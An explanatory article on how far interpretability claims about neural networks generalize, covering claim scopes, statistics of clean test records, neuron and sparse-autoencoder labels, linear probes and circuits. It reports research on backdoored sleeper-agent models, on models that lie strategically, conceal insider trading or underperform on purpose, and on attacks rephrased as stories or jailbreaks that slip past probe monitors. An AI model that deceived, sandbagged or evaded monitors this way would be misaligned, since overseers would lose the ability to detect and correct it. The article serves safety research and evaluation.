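# Interpretability claims about all inputs and interpretability claims about a dataset

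## What an explanation is claimed to cover

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute between input and output, and how those computations lead to what the networks do. Researchers might explain, for example, that a handful of components in a language model copies a name from earlier in the sentence, or that a pattern of internal numbers tracks whether a statement is true. Every explanation covers some set of inputs. A few cover every input the network could receive, but most are based on hundreds or thousands of examples, and the evidence supports them only for similar inputs.

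A universal claim holds for every input in a stated set, called its input domain. A dataset-relative claim is supported only on a given set of inputs, or on average over the distribution they came from. The difference matters most in safety work, where people want to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats being able to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" as part of understanding it.

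### Weights, activations and the usual tools

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and they are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they can change when the input does. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the network's computation as a recursion. The input x is layer zero, a⁽⁰⁾ = x, and each later layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The weights determine each function f⁽ˡ⁾, so the functions stay the same when x changes.

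A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means replacing part of the computation with another value (zero, a mean, or the value from a different input) and seeing what changes. If ablating everything outside the circuit barely changes the output, the circuit has high faithfulness, meaning that it closely reproduces the full network's behaviour. For language models, researchers often measure faithfulness with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

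Ablations and probes both need inputs to run on. Somebody has to choose them, and the choice is where the question of scope starts.

### Six scopes

Let φ(x) be a true-or-false statement about a single input x, such as "on x, the model does not do B" or "on x, the circuit picks the same next token as the full model". Let ℓ(x) be a numerical error on x, such as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. Claims that use the same φ or ℓ can cover very different sets of inputs.

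| Scope | Formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One input x₀ | φ(x₀) | Every other input |
| A finite sample x₁, …, xₙ | φ(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n | Everything outside the sample |
| An average over a distribution D | E(ℓ(x)) ≤ ε, with x drawn from D | Large errors on uncommon inputs |
| A high percentile of D | P(φ(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D | A share ε of D, and whatever D never yields |
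| A continuous region around x* | φ(x) for all x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ r | Everything farther than r from x* |
| Every input in a domain X | φ(x) for all x ∈ X | Inputs outside X |

Claims about a single input are more common than they might seem. Joshi and colleagues consider a prompt that got past a model's safety training and ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A good answer is informative about that one run of the network, but applying it to another prompt requires a further model of how the network behaves. Ablations averaged over a set of prompts support a broader claim, but on Joshi and colleagues' account they still show only what the ablation does under the tested conditions.

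A claim about a single input can also contain a "for all", which makes it look broader than it is. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and somebody shows that a certain patch of pixels guarantees that label whatever the other pixels are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such a patch a local sufficient reason. Its definition covers every possible value of the other pixels, but only for one photograph. The universal version requires the same set of pixel positions to suffice for every photograph in the domain. This condition is so strict that the explanation often has to include nearly all the input features, and then it explains little. That is the main reason this literature has moved to probabilistic definitions.

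Generalizing from a finite sample to a distribution is ordinary statistical inference, which requires the sample to be drawn at random from that distribution. Interpretability datasets are often not drawn this way. For example, 500 sentences written from a template are a sample of what the template can produce, and it is hard to say what larger population the results describe.

Interpretability researchers usually report averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends a set of scores for judging whether a circuit produces a behaviour. The sufficiency score is the model's average performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, divided by its average performance when intact. The necessity score is one minus the corresponding ratio with the circuit itself ablated. Both scores average over inputs that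 show the behaviour. For example, if the full model scores 1 on each of a thousand prompts, a circuit that scores 0.99 on every prompt has a sufficiency score of 0.99. So does a circuit that scores 1 on 990 prompts and 0 on the other ten, even though it is completely wrong about the model on those ten.

An average error weakly limits how often large errors occur. If the error ℓ(x) is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(ℓ(x) ≥ t) ≤ E(ℓ(x))/t. An average KL divergence of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1% of D can have a divergence of 1 or more, but it doesn't limit how large the divergence on those inputs can be.

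Percentile claims address the tail directly. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a definition that requires a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution. It argues that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy and that most real inputs do not come from an adversary. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) ties the percentile to the number of queries. The 99th percentile of risk indicates what to expect in 100 queries, and the 99.99th indicates what to expect in 10,000.

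Setting the probability to 1 turns a percentile claim into a universal one only if the distribution D gives every input in the domain some weight. Bassan and colleagues recover their for-all definitions this way. They also allow a finite dataset to stand in for D, which is common practice, and then a probability of 1 means only that the claim holds for every item in the dataset. In their probabilistic setting, a "global" explanation needs to hold only well enough on average over inputs, and their efficient algorithms for global explanations of neural networks apply when the distribution is a fixed dataset.

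Region claims come from work on image classifiers, where a change too small to see can flip the label. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) addresses whether the prediction stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of a test point. Such a neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, and a proof covers all of them, so the claim is universal within that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood may still be a tiny part of the input space. Neither a region claim nor a percentile claim implies the other, since D may almost never produce an input inside the region.

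Only the last row of the table implies all the others, for inputs and distributions that stay inside X. Verifiers, programs that prove or refute a property throughout an input domain, are designed to check claims in this row or the one above it. How useful such a proof is depends on X. For example, a proof over "all sums of two numbers below 100" is of little use to someone worried about "all strings of up to 1,000 tokens".

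### "Never" and "can"

The statement "the model never does B" means that for every input x in the domain X, the output on x does not show B. Its denial, "the model can do B", means that the output shows B for at least one x in X. One example is enough to prove the denial, but proving the original statement by examples requires checking every input in X.

Several familiar safety claims are universal even though they don't contain "all" or "never". The claim that a model has no backdoor (a planted behaviour that a hidden trigger in the input sets off) covers every possible trigger. The claim that a model lacks a capability means that no prompt brings it out. "This circuit is the refusal mechanism" is also universal if it means that nothing else in the network ever produces a refusal. Joshi and colleagues use a nearly identical sentence as their example of a claim that an ablation result does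 not justify.

Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks for which looking inside the model is most necessary, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. They are clearly right about behavioural tests, but the need to look inside the model does not mean that the available methods can verify absence. The causal scores their survey recommends are averages over inputs, so a circuit could score perfectly and still be established only for the dataset used.

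Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 999 times and a usable answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore work with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour. They found that this probability is small but nonzero for many queries, even among attempts that looked like failures. Under ordinary sampling every token has at least a tiny probability, so the claim that a model never shows a behaviour is strictly false for almost any behaviour that consists of writing some text. A universal claim worth arguing about therefore includes a threshold τ: for all x in X, the elicitation probability on x is at most τ.

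### Where the evidence comes from is a separate question

Whether a claim comes from reading the weights or from watching the activations does not settle which inputs it covers. People often confuse the two questions because the weights do not depend on the input. They suppose that anything read from the weights holds for all inputs, and that anything learned from activations holds only for a dataset. This is partly right. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field mostly studies activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them, and most of the field's findings are relative to a dataset.

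Suppose an artificial neuron outputs max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3), and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 is at most 2 − 0 − 3 = −1, which proves the universal claim that the neuron outputs zero on every input in the domain. Running the neuron on a thousand random points and seeing only zeros would give the same claim only dataset-relative support. If the inputs can range up to 2, the claim becomes false even though the weights are the same, because the input (2, 0) gives 4 − 0 − 3 = 1.

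Activations can support a claim about all inputs when there are few enough inputs to test every one. A network that adds two numbers modulo 100 has 10,000 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all. A claim based on weights can still be limited to a dataset. Suppose a researcher sees a large positive weight from neuron A to neuron B and concludes that A switches B on. The connection is there on every input, but whether B fires also depends on everything else that feeds into it. If the researcher checks whether B fires on 500 prompts, the conclusion about behaviour covers only those prompts.

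"All" can also refer to the parts of the network rather than its inputs, which adds to the confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper on how networks pack many features into few neurons, suggests that enumerating all of a model's features could give confidence that it will never deliberately deceive, and refers to a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of computation. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an essay on what safety would require of interpretability, similarly distinguishes best-case transparency, which explains a chosen piece of the model, from worst-case transparency, which answers whether some property exists anywhere in the model. Part of the motive for worst-case transparency is that a model that pretended to comply during training might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate.

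An explanation that covers every part of a network could support a claim about all inputs, because no input can trigger a mechanism the network doesn't contain. The inference is sound, but it depends on the search finding every part. If the researcher lists the parts by recording activations on a dataset, the list can miss a part that is inactive on that dataset, so the explanation supports a claim only about the dataset.

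### A million clean tests

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and somebody may have planted a five-token trigger in it. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible triggers. An evaluator runs the model on a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary user traffic, and the model behaves well on every one.

If the true failure rate on such traffic is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, known as the rule of three, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n trials without a failure runs from 0 to about 3/n. A million clean tests therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures per million.

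The rule is standard in medicine, where the same problem arises when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how regulators weigh drug-safety evidence, warns that a drug may still cause an adverse event that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were, and evaluators of AI models should ask the same. If a grader overlooks half of the bad outputs, the bound applies only to the half it detects.

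A failure rate of 3 in a million allows 3,000 failures over a billion such queries. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands. With a thousand clean tests, the bound is 3 in a thousand, which allows three million failures over the same billion queries. An evaluator would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) rejects random sampling because sound guarantees about rare events require an intractably large number of samples.

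All of this holds only if the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that break a dangerous task into ordered milestones and test an AI agent a few times at each. It calls an all-zero record a clean sheet. To draw conclusions about deployment, the evaluator must assume that success rates in real use are no higher than those measured in the test, at any point and after any history. The test does not check this assumption. A cap on the average rate across campaigns is not enough. Suppose every attempt succeeds in one campaign out of a thousand, and every attempt fails in the rest. Each of two steps, tested from a fresh start, then succeeds one time in a thousand. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of completing both steps in two attempts, but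 the actual chance is one in a thousand.

Even granting the assumption, the same record of no successes can support very different claims. In one of their examples, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. The results support that claim for a campaign of at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

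The trigger is a harder case than any of these, because the person who planted it does not draw prompts at random and needs only one query to use it. Suppose the evaluator had searched for it by adding a fresh random five-token string to each of the million prompts. The chance of hitting the trigger would have been about 3 in 10¹⁸. The record would almost certainly have been clean whether or not the trigger existed, so it is almost no evidence either way. Trying every five-token string at a billion a second would take about ten million years. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes a similar point about image classifiers, noting that the inputs that fool them often fill a negligible part of the input space, so safety-critical uses typically need worst-case analysis.

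## Neurons, features and probes described from a dataset

To label a neuron in a language model, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation on each passage, and read the passages with the highest activations. If the top ten are all about football, they call it a football neuron. The evidence for this label comes only from the top passages in one collection, and a different collection gives different top passages, yet the label can sound like a claim about what the neuron does on any input.

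Language models now do much of the reading of activating passages. In the standard procedure, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe it in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, one model reads the passages and writes a short description, and another uses the description to predict where the neuron will activate in new text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a common version in which the labelling model is given each token paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Showing it more than five to ten top passages seems to help little. The prediction step tests the description on new text, but that text normally comes from the same kind of corpus as the original passages.

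### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model from 2018, tiny by current standards, that turns a sentence into vectors of 768 numbers. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by one final-layer vector x. A neuron's activation is one entry of x, which equals the inner product ⟨x, v⟩ with a vector v that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The same formula works for any direction v, so they could also sort the sentences along random directions that match no neuron.

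On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list had a clear pattern, but anyone who had seen only one list would have had the wrong idea of what activates the neuron.

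Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the ten were top-activating or drawn at random, and a pattern counted only if two people found it. They found patterns for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%).

The result for random directions is more troubling than the differences between corpora, which researchers could address by reading more corpora. If a random direction looks as meaningful as a neuron, a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

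Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by geometry. The four corpora occupy regions of BERT's vector space different enough that a linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar, whatever the direction means. In another corpus, a different cluster lies farthest along the same direction. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, one of whom found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

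The study distinguishes three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences that involve the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction too, but the direction is meaningful only in the region where that dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, and no direction leads steadily towards it.

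BERT has some global directions. The researchers took 915 common tokens, divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than would do so in all four by chance, but most of the trends found in one corpus do not hold in all the others.

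### Features learned from a dataset

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now tend to label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions for describing another network's activations. It encodes an activation vector a as a longer vector z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds a as Dz. Each column of the matrix D is one feature, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. In the classic version, training minimizes the average of

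‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over the tokens of a training corpus. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

The autoencoder's objective is an average over a corpus, so the data affect which features it learns. The data also affect how people label those features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose the only French text in a corpus is medical and the only medical text is French. Then one merged feature for "French and medical" reconstructs the activations as well as two separate features would, with a smaller penalty. The resulting dictionary has no feature that properly describes what the model computes on an English medical text.

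Kissane and colleagues (2024) found a realistic version of the problem in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two autoencoders of the same size on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens of web text for one and 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations for the other. They then tried to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activation on harmful instructions and its average on harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to do better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder. They suspect that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that an autoencoder trained on it gains too little from using a feature to represent them.

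The usual quality scores barely reflected this. One such score measures how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations, and on chat data the two dictionaries recovered 95.1% and 96.2% of the model's performance. A score averaged over tokens can be high even when the feature that matters for safety is missing. The study covers one tiny model and one autoencoder per dataset, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

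The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes. But in one setup on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close counterpart in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. For a fixed number of tokens, random samples generally gave better reconstruction, while deliberately varied samples often gave features that were easier to describe.

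Some of this instability comes from the autoencoder's random starting weights rather than the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only these weights and found that autoencoders for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This weakens the hope, raised in *Toy Models of Superposition*, of enumerating every feature and checking that none is dangerous. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on text that the model itself had generated. Their features agreed across random starts more often than with training on instruction datasets, but less often than with training on web text.

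### Whether labels hold for new text

Even with the dictionary fixed, a feature's label can imply too much. The label "harmful requests" suggests that the feature activates only on harmful requests and that it activates on all of them. The top-activating passages are evidence only about the first claim.

Tian and colleagues tested the second by having a language model write ten new passages resembling each feature's activating examples, then counting how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on the standard interpretability test, 82 activated on at most half of their new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters found the passages to be good imitations, judging 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

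About 94% of these features did reasonably well, which is better than one might expect from the BERT study. But the test required at least 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text, and it excluded features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed both filters. The filters largely excluded features for rare situations, the features a safety auditor would most want to trust.

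*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) changed the language instead. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one to the other without changing the words. Karne took features of Gemma 3 27B that had topic labels and that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. In a late layer, these features failed to activate on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. This comparison slightly favors English, because Karne selected features that activated on the English originals. Neither Serbian script had that advantage, and the features still missed more of the Cyrillic versions (34.6%) than the Latin ones (25.6%). A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't indicate that the feature can miss its topic in another language or script. The model may still recognize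 the topic through some other feature, a possibility Karne did not examine.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features labelled as deception did not detect or prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It suggests that either the automatic labels describe the features badly, or strategic lying comes from computations spread too widely for single features to capture.

### Training a linear probe

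A researcher who already knows what to look for can skip the dictionary and train a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind did this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They began with texts that people had labelled as attacks (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), ran the language model on each, and saved the activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, one per token, from a middle layer. The simplest linear probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector w and averages the results:

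f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Adding a constant b and applying the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns f into a score p = σ(f + b) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) over the training texts, which pushes p towards 1 for attacks and towards 0 for everything else.

The probe then flags a text when p exceeds a threshold τ. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose τ on a separate validation set by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests the largest weight because real attacks are very rare.

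The formula gives a score for any input, but what the score means depends on the data used to set w, b and τ. Training chooses w only for how well it separates the labelled examples. If every harmful example is a command and every harmless one is a question, a probe that detects commands will classify every example correctly.

### Probes outside their training data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful prompts learn shortcuts like this. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but between 0 and 43% on two collections of harmful prompts not used in training. Classifiers trained on those two collections scored above 98% on them, so the activations did contain the information needed to classify these prompts.

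They then edited the harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the edited prompts as harmful. Rephrasing these prompts removed most of the errors, which suggests that the classifiers had learned how harmful prompts tend to be phrased. Alarming words also caused false positives, at a rate of 40% to 80% on safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes' high accuracy there was not strong evidence that they detected anything beyond wording.

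Deception is harder to test because researchers first have to get a model to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on instructed lying and on role play, then tested the probes on more realistic cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, repeated the role-play version on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Probes trained on role play reached 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on examples from each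 test dataset reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively.

Here too the activations contained the information, but the probe had learned a direction that did not transfer. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 main directions of variation and searched for a few on which a role-play probe would transfer well. With 8 to 15 of these directions, the probe nearly matched probes trained on the target data. But the search used labelled examples from the target data, which nobody would have for an unknown kind of deception. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions alone, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

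Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, which the probe may have detected, so changing the subject was a weaker test than it seemed. Transfer is less reliable when the source of the behaviour changes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), probes trained on models prompted to underperform did not work on one of the models trained to underperform.

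Sparse autoencoder features have no clear advantage over linear probes in generalizing to other datasets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the dataset they searched, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, both ranged from good to useless. Some other features did work well on those datasets, but the original search had not picked them.

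Kramár and colleagues report the most detailed error rates, having tested their probes on several kinds of input that would occur in deployment. The classifiers they compared include the averaging linear probe described above, a more elaborate probe that finds the highest-scoring short stretch of text, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request.

| Kind of error | Averaging linear probe | Short-stretch probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
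|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

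Averaging explains the failure on long prompts. Suppose each of an attack's 100 tokens adds 5 to the sum and every other token adds −1. With 20 other tokens, the average is 4, and the probe flags the prompt. With the same attack in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99, and the probe does not flag it. Taking the highest-scoring stretch instead of the average prevents this dilution, which let the second probe handle long prompts after training only on short ones.

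### Probes on models with a known backdoor

One notable success for probes involved "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained with a backdoor. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) wanted to tell from the model's activations on the prompt whether it was about to misbehave.

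The probe needed only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". Subtracting the "yes" text's last-token activation in a middle layer from the "no" text's gave a direction, and a new prompt's score was the projection of its last-token activation onto that direction. The scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned years, code or security holes. Similar questions gave AUROCs over 99%, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

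The designers built the probe without using the trigger, but they needed the trigger to test whether the probe worked. They knew that the model had a backdoor, what set it off and which requests it affected, so they could write prompts with and without the trigger and label each one. They note that triggered examples would not be available in a real case. An auditor with an unfamiliar model could compute the same direction in minutes, but low scores on ordinary prompts would be no better evidence against a backdoor than a million clean tests. Searching for an unknown trigger requires other tools.

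The control experiments suggest that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though finding it required the labelled test prompts. Directions derived from questions with obvious answers that had nothing to do with danger reached up to 98.7%. The method found no separation in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor training, so the signal did come from the backdoor. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

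### Probes as monitors

Much of this criticism matters less for a monitor, which runs on every input the model receives and so doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. If someone sends the trigger, the probe scores that prompt. The probe needs a low miss rate on the harmful inputs that arrive and a low false alarm rate on the harmless ones, but nobody has to show that w means "harm" or "deception" on all possible inputs. Claims about these two rates are relative to the dataset of deployment inputs, and developers can test them.

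Probes also need so little extra computation that they can run on everything, because they use activations the model already computes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, judge their probes by error rates and do not claim to know what the learned directions represent.

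Low error rates can still produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million short requests are attacks. At the rates in the table, the short-stretch probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 70,000 ordinary requests. One solution is to use the probe for the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

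The reply is weaker when an attacker is trying to get past the probe, because the attacker helps decide which inputs arrive. The short-stretch probe missed 8.58% of short attacks as originally written and 42.46% after another model rewrote them as stories. An error rate measured on last month's traffic doesn't cover a style of attack invented this month, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

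For deception, the main obstacle is getting labels. A security expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for an attack, so a developer can measure the miss rate on real traffic. But nobody can label unnoticed lies in deployed conversations, so the developer has to estimate the miss rate from staged deception, such as role play or planted backdoors. Yoo and Skapars found an AUROC of 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, which suggests that results from one staged setting can be a poor guide to another.

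## Circuits found on a task's inputs

A circuit is meant to explain how a model computes something, whereas a probe can detect a property without showing how the model computes or uses it. Researchers find a circuit by running the model on prompts for one task, and they usually check it on more prompts of the same kind. Yet people often speak of "the circuit" for a task as if the model had only one and used it on all of the task's inputs.

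### Finding a circuit step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It is still the best-known circuit in a language model. In the IOI task, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

The researchers first wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. For each prompt, they computed the logit difference, the raw score the model gives the right name (Mary) minus the raw score it gives the wrong one (John). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

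Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual value, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but have no right answer.

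They then worked backwards from the output. For each head in turn, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its value on a three-name sentence and measured how far the logit difference fell. A few heads in the last layers mattered most. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Repeating the test one stage back revealed heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and another round revealed heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. The finished circuit has 26 heads. They proposed that it finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

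Finally, they ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and compared the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. The full model's average is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. They left the model's other main layers intact throughout, so the test shows only that these heads are nearly enough when those layers work normally.

Newer methods automate the search for circuits. They score every connection between components on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80% (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). The dataset therefore affects both which connections the method keeps and how faithful the resulting circuit appears.

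### What average faithfulness can miss

Wang and colleagues' score is the difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model scored 3.56 on every prompt, while a circuit scored 7.12 on half of them and 0 on the other half. Their averages would be equal, so the circuit would have perfect faithfulness even though its score differed from the model's on every prompt. Averaging the KL divergence avoids this problem because a KL divergence is never negative.

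A circuit can also match the model's average while leaving out components that the model can use. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They therefore added a stricter test, in which the circuit and the model should stay close even after the same heads are removed from both. Removing randomly chosen heads produced small gaps, but a search for bad choices found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had an average gap of 0.1, but it failed the stricter test more easily.

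Different circuits can be highly faithful on the same task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which compares discovery methods, includes an IOI circuit that is as faithful as the others but contains none of the standard heads.

A faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's scores could easily take it for one mechanism.

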